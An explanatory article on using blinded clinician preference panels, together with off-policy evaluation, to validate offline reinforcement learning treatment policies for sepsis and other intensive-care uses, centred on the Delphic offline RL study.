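# Using blinded clinician preference ratings to validate offline reinforcement learning treatment policies, and their limits

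## Why clinicians are asked to judge treatment policies learned from records

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn a decision rule from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. Applied to hospital records, it produces a treatment policy, which maps a patient's recorded state to a treatment or to probabilities over treatments. Researchers have derived such policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and stroke, among other uses. These policies are hard to test because researchers cannot simply use an untried policy to treat patients, and estimating its effect from old records requires strong assumptions. Some researchers therefore ask clinicians to judge the policies in a blinded preference panel. The clinicians look at the course of a patient's illness, often a synthetic one from a simulator or learned model, and choose the better of two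 recommended treatments without knowing which policy produced which.

### A running example: fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and clinicians can raise it with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. When fluids alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, the patient has septic shock, which has a hospital mortality of over 40% according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

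Clinicians have discretion over how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give. The current international guidance, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. It rates the evidence for that order as very low certainty. For patients who still have poor blood flow to their organs after the initial fluid, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. Too much fluid can damage organs, and the harm may take days to show.

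The best-known attempt to learn the answer from records is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). Most of the vocabulary used here comes from it. The *state* is what the records hold about a patient at one moment, here 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory values, summarised every four hours. The *action* is the treatment over the next four hours, here one of 25 combinations of five fluid dose levels and five vasopressor dose levels. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, here positive for survival and negative for death. A *trajectory* is one patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards, and a *policy*, written π, is any rule for picking the actions.

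The *value* of a policy is the total reward that patients would collect on average if the policy treated them, with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

Here s is the starting state, r_t the reward at step t, T the last step, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which survival earns a reward of 100 and death a reward of −100, both at the end of the stay. If 21% of patients die, the average final reward is 79 − 21 = 58. With γ = 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, the discount is 0.95 to the power 13, or about 0.51, so the value of the physicians' policy is about 30.

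### Learning without trying anything

The *behaviour policy* is how the clinicians in the records chose treatments. It isn't recorded directly, so analysts estimate the probability that clinicians chose each treatment in each state. *Behaviour cloning* only imitates this policy, using ordinary supervised learning. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, used a typical version, a neural network trained to predict the dose the clinician gave. A clone can at best be as good as the practice it copies. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to improve on that practice. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a), and favours the actions with the highest estimates, whether or not clinicians usually chose them.

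That last step is where the method tends to go wrong. Some of the 25 dose combinations hardly ever occur in a given state, so their estimated values are little better than guesses. Some of these estimates are too high, and choosing the treatment with the highest estimate favours those errors. An offline learner cannot correct them by trying the treatment and observing the result. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty lowers the estimated values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises those of actions that appear in the data. These effects roughly cancel for actions that are in both groups, so the estimate drops mainly for actions that the policy favours but the records barely contain. Kumar and colleagues prove that a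 large enough penalty makes the estimate cautious, with the policy's estimated value below its true value.

When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records included almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so they provided no evidence that withholding treatment would be worse.

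### Estimating value from other people's decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a new policy's value from records that a different policy produced. Its basic tool is importance sampling, which reweights past patients' records to resemble those the new policy would have produced. Each patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would have given the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the clinicians would have given it.

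Take 100 invented patients in the same recorded state, with one decision each and a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Clinicians' probability | New policy's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids only | 80 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Fluids and vasopressor | 20 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

Under the clinicians' treatment, 76% of patients survived. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is the sum of the survivors' weights divided by the number of patients: (60 × 0.125 + 16 × 4.5) / 100 = 0.795, or 79.5%. This is 3.5 percentage points higher than the clinicians' rate.

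The estimate depends almost entirely on the 20 patients who received a vasopressor, each of whom counts 36 times as much as a patient on fluids alone. If one more of those 20 had died, the estimate would have dropped to 75% and the gain would have become a loss. One more death among the other 80 would have changed the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. A common formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 25 patients instead of 100. If the new policy had matched the clinicians exactly, every weight would have been 1 and the effective sample size would have been 100.

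This problem is much worse for sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply. Suppose each patient faces three decisions, with the same probabilities each time. The new policy would usually choose the vasopressor at all three. Clinicians would do so for 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of patients, or fewer than one in a sample of 100. If the sample includes one such patient, the weight is 4.5 cubed, about 91, and that patient's outcome dominates the estimate. If it includes none, the estimate provides almost no information about the policy's usual course of treatment. Intensive-care stays involve a dozen steps or more, and many learned policies are deterministic, so every patient whose treatment departed from the recommendation even once gets a weight of zero. Gottesman and colleagues found that only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight.

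Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. Other methods estimate a policy's value from a model of how patients respond, so errors in the model carry over to the estimate. None of these methods can make up for a lack of patients who received the treatment in question. The records contain less evidence about a policy the further it departs from ordinary practice, but a policy that always matches ordinary practice would be of little use.

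### The factor missing from the records

A *hidden confounder* is a factor that influenced both the treatment chosen and the outcome but is missing from the records. Severity of illness is the obvious candidate. The next table shows 200 invented patients who look alike in the records, although some were sicker and the clinicians at the bedside could tell.

| Patients | Lower vasopressor dose | Higher vasopressor dose |
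|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 8 of 80 died (10%) | 1 of 20 died (5%) |
| Sicker | 10 of 20 died (50%) | 32 of 80 died (40%) |
| All, as the records show them | 18 of 100 died (18%) | 33 of 100 died (33%) |

Within each group, the higher dose saves lives. In the bottom row, the only one available to an algorithm, the higher dose appears to nearly double the death rate, because it went mostly to the patients most likely to die. Importance sampling does not correct this. Using the bottom row alone, it estimates survival at 67% if everyone gets the higher dose and 82% if everyone gets the lower one. The true figures for these 200 patients are 77.5% and 70%.

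*Confounding strength*, written Γ, is the largest ratio by which the hidden factor changes the probability of a treatment. Here sicker patients got the higher dose with probability 0.8 and other patients with probability 0.2, so Γ is 4. A value of 1 would mean no confounding.

More records of the same kind would not help either, because different explanations can fit them equally well. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) calls these explanations "worlds". In one world, severity drives both dose and death, as in the table. In another, there is no hidden factor and the higher dose itself kills people. Both produce the same bottom row, but they call for opposite policies. In the sepsis simulator used for some of the paper's experiments, the hidden factor was diabetes, which the simulated clinician knew about but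 the dataset left out. Real records have many such gaps. For example, SCCM's guidance lists mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs of unstable shock, which may justify starting vasopressors at once, but a table of vital signs and laboratory results contains neither.

CQL does not fix this, because it penalizes rare actions and both doses in the table are common. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that algorithmic conservatism is "not a certificate of clinical safety".

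### What a blinded panel adds

A panel of clinicians can judge a policy without relying on the reward function or importance weights. Each clinician reads the case, compares two recommendations and picks one, as six expert clinicians did for Pace and colleagues.

A clinician can compare two doses for a patient without relying on the reward function, which is useful because people set rewards by hand and the results can be odd. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, examine a 2025 study that learned when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor often added to the usual first drug, norepinephrine. The reward took off 20 points for a death and gave 1 point for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Murray and colleagues point out that such small rewards accumulate and may outweigh the penalty for dying; before discounting, twenty dose reductions cancel a death. The policy will still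 score well on an off-policy estimate that uses the same reward. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports a subtler problem in a stroke registry, where an apparent gain over physicians faded once the analysis removed the patients' initial prognosis from the reward. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that random treatment scored better than reinforcement learning on sepsis data under some combinations of reward and evaluation method.

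Because a panel doesn't rely on importance weights, it can judge a recommendation in a state where no recorded patient received it, whereas importance sampling has no data to use there. A panel can also catch some errors caused by confounding. An intensive-care physician knows why high doses and deaths go together, and would probably have rejected the policy that left the sickest patients nearly untreated as soon as they saw it. Gottesman and colleagues advise asking expert clinicians to check face validity when the quantitative results are inconclusive.

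The panel, however, replaces the reward and the weights with opinion alone. The raters trained in much the same practice that produced the records, so they may mark down a correct policy because it is unfamiliar. For example, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time in the hospitals that supplied the AI Clinician's test data, and its recommendations would have raised that to 30%. If a panel had disliked the change, its ratings would have shown that clinicians disagreed with the policy but not who was right, because preferences don't measure patient outcomes. Raters also can't allow for a factor missing from the records in a particular case if the case description leaves it out too.

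### Training on preferences and counting agreement

Two other practices also rely on clinicians' judgement, and it is easy to confuse them with a validation panel.

One approach uses preferences as training data. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. They turned the scores into pairs of better and worse courses, and fitted a reward function to the pairs. If R_i and R_j are the total rewards of two trajectories, they modelled the probability that the first is better as exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)). An offline algorithm with a CQL penalty then learned doses of fluids and vasopressors that maximise the fitted reward. To check the language model's scores, three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries.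 Similarly, *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases where clinicians override an AI system's recommendation.

These preferences define the policy's objective, so they cannot also serve as independent evidence that the policy is good. A policy trained to match a set of judgements will tend to score well on them even where they are mistaken, so ratings used for validation have to be kept out of training. *ResidencyRL* (2026) is an example of collecting ratings after training, although it tested a general medical model trained in simulated clinical encounters, not a policy learned from records. Clinicians compared the trained model blind with its untrained baseline on 97 cases, and on overall impression they preferred the trained model in 87.6% of them.

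The other practice is to count how often a policy's recommendation matches the recorded treatment, which is inexpensive and needs no panel. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) reports this measure for two policies that dose fluids and vasopressors. Over whole stays, the standard method matched clinicians 69% of the time and Wanjari's new method 64%. Over the last few steps of each stay, the standard method matched 75% of the time and the new one 86%, and Wanjari offers this second comparison as validation. But higher agreement does not necessarily mean a better policy. A policy that copied clinicians exactly would score perfectly without improving treatment, and a lower score may reflect better or worse treatment.

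A variant of this check also uses patient outcomes. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came close to the AI Clinician's suggestions, and rose as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for a learned policy of their own, a policy that picks doses at random, and one that never treats anybody. All three gave U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable, so the shape alone is not good evidence for a policy. For the policy that never treats, the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive more and die more often. The other two curves look alike because most of the available dose levels are close to zero on the scale of the plot. No clinician in either analysis saw the policy's recommendation beside an alternative and judged which was better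 for the patient.

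## A complete example: six clinicians compare policies for intensive care

Pace and colleagues developed a method for learning treatment policies that accounts for hidden confounders, and they tested it partly by asking six clinicians to judge its recommendations. The panel was small, but the researchers describe most of its procedure. They also estimated the policies' value from hospital records, so readers can compare those estimates with the clinicians' judgments.

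### How the Delphic method works

The researchers call their method Delphic offline reinforcement learning, with "delphic" meaning obscure or ambiguous. It measures how much a treatment's value varies across the "worlds" from the previous section, the different explanations that fit the same records. The more the value varies, the more the method penalises the treatment.

To do this, the researchers train a set of models, each representing one possible world. A world model has three parts: a distribution for the hidden factor, a model of how clinicians chose treatments given the recorded state and the hidden factor, and a model of the long-run reward that followed. The researchers train all the models on the same records but vary the assumptions about the hidden factor, such as whether it has one dimension or sixteen. They used 15 world models for the hospital records.

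Each world model then estimates the value of an action under the current policy. If the estimates are close, the hidden factor makes little difference to that action. If they are far apart, the action may be good or bad depending on which world is real. Pace and colleagues define delphic uncertainty as the variance of these estimates:

$$u_d^{\pi}(s,a)=\operatorname{Var}_w\left(Q_w^{\pi}(s,a)\right)$$

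Here w ranges over the world models, and $Q_w^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the estimate from world w for action a in state s under policy π. Delphic uncertainty is separate from two more familiar kinds, which come from chance in patients' outcomes and from limited records. In a sepsis simulator, adding patients reduced the uncertainty from limited records but not the delphic uncertainty, which grew as the researchers strengthened the confounding.

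An offline algorithm learns by repeatedly moving its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward at that step plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. The Delphic method lowers the target:

$$Q'_{\text{target}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)-\lambda\,u_d^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Pace and colleagues tried four values between 0.001 and 1 for λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, and kept the policy with the best off-policy estimate on a validation set. The Delphic policy adds this penalty to the one already in CQL, its underlying algorithm, so plain CQL is the natural baseline for judging the new penalty's effect.

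Pace and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small artificial problem in which three actions have average recorded rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. An ordinary learner therefore picks the first or the third. But the decision-maker in the records knew the hidden factor and tended to choose those two actions when it made them more rewarding. For a policy without access to the factor, the true averages are 0.41, 0.5 and 0.41, so the second action is best. After training on 5,000 records, the world models' estimates varied widely for the first and third actions (with uncertainties of 0.29 and 0.28) but hardly at all for the second (0.02), and the Delphic method chose the second.

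The penalty depends on which worlds the researchers include. If all the worlds share a wrong assumption, they may produce the same wrong value, which would make the penalty too small. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that how best to choose the set is still an open question. Their choice worked well in the sepsis simulator, where they could run each policy and observe what happened. At a confounding strength of 46, the Delphic policy scored 54.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 38.5 for behaviour cloning and 31.1 for CQL. A variant that used only the most pessimistic world scored 18.1. They could not run the policies on real patients, so for hospital records they relied on off-policy evaluation and the clinicians.

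### The policies in the comparison

The hospital records came from HiRID, a public dataset of more than 33,000 admissions to an intensive care unit at Bern University Hospital. Each hour, for up to 20 hours, a policy chose whether to give fluids and whether to give vasopressors, so it had four possible actions, compared with 25 for the AI Clinician. The reward did not include survival and was −1 for each hour in circulatory failure, 1 for each hour outside it, and 2 for the hour after a recovery.

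To create confounding that they could measure, the researchers removed up to 14 variables from the training records, including age, weight, sedation, surgical status and several diagnoses. The clinicians in Bern had known these facts when they chose treatments, but the policies had to learn without them. The researchers' two lists of the 14 variables differ in one item, with sepsis in one and emergency status in the other.

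The researchers estimated the confounding strength Γ by grouping the records by severity of illness, treatment and the values of the removed variables, and then taking the largest ratio between treatment probabilities. Removing age alone gave a Γ of 48.2, removing intoxication alone gave 1.2, and removing all 14 variables gave about 200. The last figure is rough because it is a maximum over many groups, some of which must be small. They set Γ to 1 when they removed nothing, which means only that they had added no confounding. Pace and colleagues note that the original records lack other information that influences treatment, such as medical history and socio-economic factors.

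The clinicians judged two policies, the Delphic policy and CQL, against a comparator policy, behaviour cloning.

### How the panel worked

The researchers made synthetic patient trajectories by drawing a value for each variable at random from the intensive-care data. They then varied how much the raters knew about the patient. The table lists the facts given to raters in each of the five information conditions.

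| Variables hidden | Γ | Patient context shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | All 14 variables |
| 10 | 15 | Age, neurological diagnosis, trauma diagnosis, surgery |
| 11 | 20 | Age, neurological diagnosis, surgery |
| 13 | 100 | Age |
| 14 | about 200 | None |

In each condition, the policies had learned from records that lacked the same variables as the case descriptions the clinicians read. Changing the condition therefore changed the policies as well as the descriptions, so clinicians judged a different Delphic policy with no context than with full context.

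Next, the researchers computed what each policy would recommend at the end of each trajectory. They kept the trajectories on which the policies disagreed, to expose possible improvements and harmful behaviour, since clinicians couldn't choose between identical recommendations. They don't say whether all three policies had to differ or only two.

They also simplified each case. The policies used about 200 variables, but the clinicians saw charts of only 12, along with whatever context the condition allowed. In the published sample, the patient is 30 years old, has neurological trauma and has not had surgery. The clinician must say whether they would give fluids at the end of the trajectory.

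The instruction in the information letter was slightly different. Participants were to choose the option they believed would lead to the best outcomes, and they could leave a question unanswered if they felt they had too little information. What a doctor would do is usually, but not always, what the doctor thinks would work best. In the main text, Pace and colleagues write that the clinicians ranked policies by "observed patient outcomes". This is misleading because each case stopped at the decision, so the clinicians had no later outcome to observe.

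One of the two options always came from cloning and the other from either the Delphic policy or CQL. The researchers put the options in random order and did not reveal which policy had produced each. They did tell the clinicians, in the letter, that the charts were synthetic and that the team had developed an algorithm and wanted to validate it by "measuring agreement with medical doctors".

The six raters worked in Switzerland and the United Kingdom and ranged from junior assistant doctors to heads of department. The researchers had invited certified physicians by letter, preferably those with expertise in intensive care. The local ethics committee said the study did not need its approval because the clinicians were helping to validate an algorithm and were not research subjects themselves. The researchers still asked each clinician to sign a consent form, collected the answers anonymously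 and let the clinicians withdraw at any time.

The number of ratings is less clear. Pace and colleagues collected preferences "over 45 such trajectories" but don't say how many clinicians rated each one. Pace's doctoral thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (2025), describes the physicians as a group seeing 45 trajectories, which suggests that all six saw the same ones. That would give at most 270 ratings. If the researchers divided these evenly among five conditions and two comparisons, and used each trajectory for only one comparison, each reported percentage would be based on 27 ratings of four or five synthetic patients.

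The researchers also don't report how many questions the clinicians left unanswered, how they divided the trajectories between conditions, or how often each clinician preferred each policy. They trained every policy ten times for the off-policy estimates but don't say which of the ten versions supplied the recommendations for the panel. In the letter, they said they aimed to release the anonymised preferences with the paper and code, but the paper itself contains only summary results.

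The procedure did not change between versions of the paper. Pace and colleagues posted the first version in June 2023, with the results in a graph and a short description, and presented the same panel at a workshop that August. The 2024 conference version added the information letter, the main percentages and a figure for agreement between raters. Pace repeats those percentages in the thesis without adding the missing counts.

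### What the clinicians preferred

The researchers report how often the clinicians chose the learned policy's recommendation over cloning's. A score of 0% would mean they always preferred cloning, and 100% would mean they always preferred the learned policy.

With all 14 variables hidden, the clinicians preferred the Delphic policy to cloning about 58% of the time, and CQL to cloning about 41% of the time. With all 14 available, they preferred cloning to both. Pace and colleagues say in the text only that both rates were below 50% in that condition, and they show the results for the three middle conditions only in the graph. They attribute the Delphic policy's lead when all 14 variables were hidden to cloning doing worse when it lacks information and the Delphic policy acting cautiously when there may be hidden confounding.

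These preferences are not strong. The clinicians agreed with one another 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance, and with only six raters any percentage is quite uncertain. The 58% also applies only to cases chosen because the policies disagreed, so it does not measure how often the Delphic policy would improve on cloning in an ordinary group of patients, many of whom would get the same recommendation from both.

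The panel did detect something counting agreement with the records would have missed. The next table shows how often, in records set aside for testing, each policy chose a different treatment from the one doctors gave.

| Policy | All 14 hidden | None hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.7% | 12.2% |
| CQL | 33.4% | 23.1% |
| Delphic | 35.2% | 21.7% |

With all 14 variables hidden, CQL and the Delphic policy departed from the doctors' choices about equally often, but the panel liked one policy's departures and disliked the other's. Ranking the policies by agreement with the doctors would have put cloning well ahead of both. The paper describes the Delphic policy as closer to the doctors' choices than the other offline methods, but in the table this is true with no variables hidden and false with all 14 hidden.

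Pace and colleagues found that the Delphic policy differed most from the doctors for patients with a score of about 15 to 20 on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rises with the severity of organ failure. For these patients it seemed to prescribe less fluid and less vasopressor, which the researchers consider reasonable given the uncertainty about adverse effects. Above a score of 20, the policy moved back towards the doctors' choices. Still, Gottesman and colleagues found that a policy's undertreatment of very sick patients can be an artefact of the records, so a clinician's judgement would be most useful here. The panel's published results are not broken down by severity, so readers can't tell whether the panel approved of the lighter treatment in the sickest patients or preferred the Delphic policy for other reasons.

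### The off-policy estimates

The researchers also estimated the value of each policy with a doubly robust method, which combines a model of the reward with importance sampling:

$$V_{DR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat{\pi}_b(a\mid s,z)}\{r-Q(s,a,z)\}+Q(s,\pi(s),z)\right]$$

The last term is the model's prediction of the policy's value. The term before it is the model's error on the treatment the patient received, weighted by the importance-sampling weight. Here z stands for the variables that were hidden from the policies during learning. The researchers gave these variables back to the evaluator, so the estimate can correct for the confounding they had created by hiding them, but not for confounding from facts the hospital never recorded.

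The table puts these estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, beside the panel's preferences.

| Measure | All 14 hidden | None hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value, Delphic | 62.2 | 67.6 |
| Estimated value, behaviour cloning | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Estimated value, CQL | 59.3 | 68.2 |
| Panel prefers Delphic to cloning | about 58% | under 50% |
| Panel prefers CQL to cloning | about 41% | under 50% |

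Under strong confounding, both checks rank the Delphic policy above cloning. Its estimated value is 2.6 points higher, and the 95% intervals, which reflect variation between the ten training runs, do not overlap. The checks agree less closely on CQL. Its estimated value is within 0.3 points of cloning's, well inside the margin of error, but the clinicians leaned towards cloning.

When nothing was hidden, off-policy evaluation put the Delphic policy 2.2 points above cloning and CQL 2.8 points above it, but the clinicians preferred cloning to both. Pace and colleagues had introduced the panel to confirm the conclusions from off-policy evaluation, but the panel's preferences did not confirm them in this case.

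Neither check can settle the dispute. The off-policy estimates measure hours of circulatory failure, which CQL and the Delphic policy were trained to minimise and cloning was not. The clinicians applied their own standards, which probably resemble those of the doctors whom cloning imitates. The estimates were also averaged over recorded patients, whereas the clinicians judged synthetic patients chosen because the policies disagreed on how to treat them.

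The weak end matters because it is closer to how a hospital would build such a system, which would include a patient's age and diagnosis if they were in the records. The argument for giving the strong end more weight is that real records may lack other facts that matter just as much. This is plausible, and it is why the researchers developed the method, but the experiment doesn't show how strong the remaining confounding is.

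The panel's ratings and the off-policy estimates can be compared this way only at the two ends. In the middle conditions, the researchers hid 10, 11 or 13 variables at once for the panel, but only one at a time for the off-policy estimates. In those single-variable estimates, the Delphic policy did better than cloning in all 14 cases, even when the hidden variable was intoxication, which hardly affected treatment. CQL did better than cloning in nine of the 14, mostly where the hidden variable was a weak confounder.

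### Comparing the Delphic policy with CQL

The researchers never asked clinicians to choose directly between the Delphic policy and CQL. Clinicians compared each one with behavior cloning, so the two can only be compared through their results against cloning.

If the Delphic policy and CQL were each compared with cloning on similar patients, the results would suggest that clinicians would prefer the Delphic policy to CQL about two times in three. The Delphic policy's 58% against cloning gives odds of 58 to 42, or 1.38, and CQL's 41% gives odds of 41 to 59, or 0.69, so the ratio is about 2. But it is doubtful that the patients were similar, because each comparison used only patients on whom its two policies disagreed. A patient on whom CQL and cloning agree can't appear in the comparison between those two, but may appear in the comparison between the Delphic policy and cloning.

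The sample question shows why this matters. Suppose every question offered a choice between fluids and no fluids, and cloning recommended no fluids. The policies could then disagree in three ways.

| Delphic | CQL | Cloning | What the clinician's answer compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | Fluids | No fluids | Both learned policies with cloning |
| Fluids | No fluids | No fluids | Delphic with both CQL and cloning |
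| No fluids | Fluids | No fluids | CQL with both Delphic and cloning |

When the Delphic policy and CQL both recommend fluids, the clinician's answer counts equally for or against both. Apart from noise, the gap between 58% and 41% would have to come from patients for whom only one of them differed from cloning. Because the other policy matched cloning for those patients, the clinician was in effect choosing between the Delphic policy and CQL. An analyst with the individual ratings could pick out these patients and compare the two policies directly, but the published percentages combine them with patients for whom the policies agreed.

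## Choosing the comparator, the question and the raters

Clinicians preferred the Delphic policy to behaviour cloning 58% of the time, but that figure depends as much on behaviour cloning as on the Delphic policy. It also depends on what the researchers asked and whom they asked. Other studies have used different comparators, questions and raters.

### The comparator

Suppose clinicians prefer a learned policy in 70% of rating pairs. What this suggests depends on the comparator.

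| Comparator | What the preference suggests | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment | The policy improves on the care these patients received | The case description may omit the reason for that care |
| New plans from other clinicians | The policy improves on what clinicians would do on paper | Clinicians may plan differently at the bedside |
| Behaviour cloning | The policy improves on typical practice | The clone may be a poor copy |
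| Guideline rule | It is worth departing from the rule | The researchers' version of the rule may be crude |
| Rival algorithm | One method is better than the other | Both may be worse than clinicians |
| Deliberately poor policy | Raters often recognise bad treatment | They still miss it in 30% of pairs |

The recorded treatment is the natural comparator for a hospital that wants to know whether a policy would improve on its current care. *CLARITY* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a system that recommends treatment for brain tumours. In this system, a language model proposes combinations of treatments, a second model predicts the risk of each from the patient's scan and clinical details, and the language model revises its proposals in response. Two medical experts read 40 cases, each with the system's recommendation and the regimen the patient had received, without knowing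 which was which. They judged the two regimens clinically equivalent in 60% of cases, preferred the system's in 35% and the physicians' in 5%. The same panel design would work for an offline reinforcement learning policy, although this system is not one.

Some of the physicians' regimens may have looked worse than they were because the case description left out the reasons for them, such as a patient's refusal of a drug. Any such omission would favour CLARITY. Using recorded treatment as the comparator also requires real patients. Pace and colleagues' synthetic patients had no recorded decision at the end of the trajectory, so the researchers needed a policy to supply one.

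Another option is to ask other clinicians what they would do for the same patient. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* for GLUCOSE, a policy that sets hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. They trained it with a version of CQL and evaluated it in three phases on the same 20 patients. Half of the patients came from the database that supplied the training records and half from a database covering many other hospitals.

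In the first phase, two senior endocrinologists wrote down the doses they would have given, and the researchers used the average as a reference. In the second, six more clinicians did the same. The table shows the average distance from the endocrinologists' reference, in units of insulin per hour.

| Source of the doses | Training database | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
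| Clinicians who treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensivists | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensivists | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |

These distances can't show that GLUCOSE is better than the endocrinologists, because any departure from their average counts as an error. In the third phase, which could show this, two other senior intensivists rated the regimens from GLUCOSE and from all eight clinicians without knowing the source of each. They rated GLUCOSE as comparable to or better than the clinicians on safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

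The eight clinicians saw the patient's whole first day, including the doses given and the glucose levels that followed, while GLUCOSE received only the data available at each hour. Desman and colleagues argue that the clinicians' advantage makes GLUCOSE's performance more impressive. But it also means the reference plan was written with hindsight, so it isn't necessarily the best plan for someone who doesn't know what will happen next.

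A behaviour-cloned policy can recommend a treatment for any patient, real or synthetic, and it draws on many clinicians' decisions. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds a policy from the treatments that clinicians chose most often in each patient state. This leaves out unusual decisions, so the policy may be better than the typical clinician. Other clones may be worse than the typical clinician. If half of clinicians would give a patient no vasopressor and half would give a high dose, a clone that learns the average dose will recommend a middling one that none of them would give. Raters may then prefer the reinforcement learning policy only because the clone is bad.

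Researchers can check for this by having a panel compare the clone with recorded care. Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, trained a network to imitate the diagnoses that primary care clinicians recorded and the tests, scans and referrals they ordered. Ten clinicians then reviewed 80 visits each. For each visit they saw one list of diagnoses and orders, either from the real visit or from a model, and marked the items they disagreed with and any that were missing. The model did about as well as the real clinicians on diagnoses but worse on orders, with a median of one problem per visit compared with zero for the real orders. A learned policy for ordering tests could therefore beat this clone and still be no better than ordinary clinicians. A second model, fine-tuned on visits to 25 clinicians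 whose colleagues rated them as skilled diagnosticians, did no better in the review.

A guideline rule is aLegible comparator because anyone can read it and see why it recommends a treatment. Researchers could turn SCCM's sepsis guidance into a rule, but the guidance leaves the approach to later fluid open. They would have to fill in the rest themselves, and a crude rule is easy to beat. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the next computer game for patients exercising an arm after a stroke. In a simulation, the learned policy earned an average reward of 3.9, compared with −488 for random choices and −1,214 for a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty. A policy could therefore beat that schedule by a wide margin and still be worse than choosing at random.

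Comparing rival algorithms helps researchers decide which method to develop. *ResidencyRL* placed the trained and untrained versions of its language model in the same supporting software, so the clinicians' preference could be credited to the training. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared two language models that plan infertility treatment. The first was trained to imitate physicians' plans. The second began as a copy of the first and was trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the physicians' decisions on matters such as the starting dose. The second model had higher average scores on automatic measures, but two specialists who reviewed 100 cases chose the first model's plan more often.

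Liu and colleagues also included the physicians' own plan, so the specialists chose the best of three. They chose the imitator 51% of the time, the reinforcement-trained model 26% and the physicians' plan 23%. These shares don't show how the physicians' plan would have done against either model alone. The specialists who chose the imitator may have ranked the physicians' plan second every time, in which case it would have beaten the reinforcement-trained model 74% to 26% in a direct comparison. The physicians' plan also came with an explanation that ChatGPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited, so the specialists weren't judging purely human work.

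A deliberately poor policy can test whether raters can tell good treatment from bad. When developers test policies in a simulator, they often include one that acts at random, as *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does to set a lower bound. None of the panels described here included a comparable policy, although it would need only a few extra cases. For patients in severe shock, researchers could ask raters to choose between a sensible recommendation and one from a policy that never treats anybody. If raters chose the sensible option 95% of the time, an even split between the learned policy and cloning would suggest that the two were similar in quality. If they chose it only 60% of the time, the even split might just mean that they couldn't judge treatments from the charts. A random policy would be less useful when the choice is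 only whether to give fluids, because it would give the sensible answer half the time.

### The question

The simplest question is "Which is better?", but it leaves each rater to decide what counts as better. In ResidencyRL, clinicians compared the trained and untrained versions on eight dimensions. They preferred the trained version in 91% of cases for completeness of information gathering and 88% for overall impression, but in only 42% for safety of the management plan. On safety, they called it a tie in 55% of cases and preferred the untrained version in 3%. The overall preference is therefore a poor guide to safety, which usually matters most for a treatment policy.

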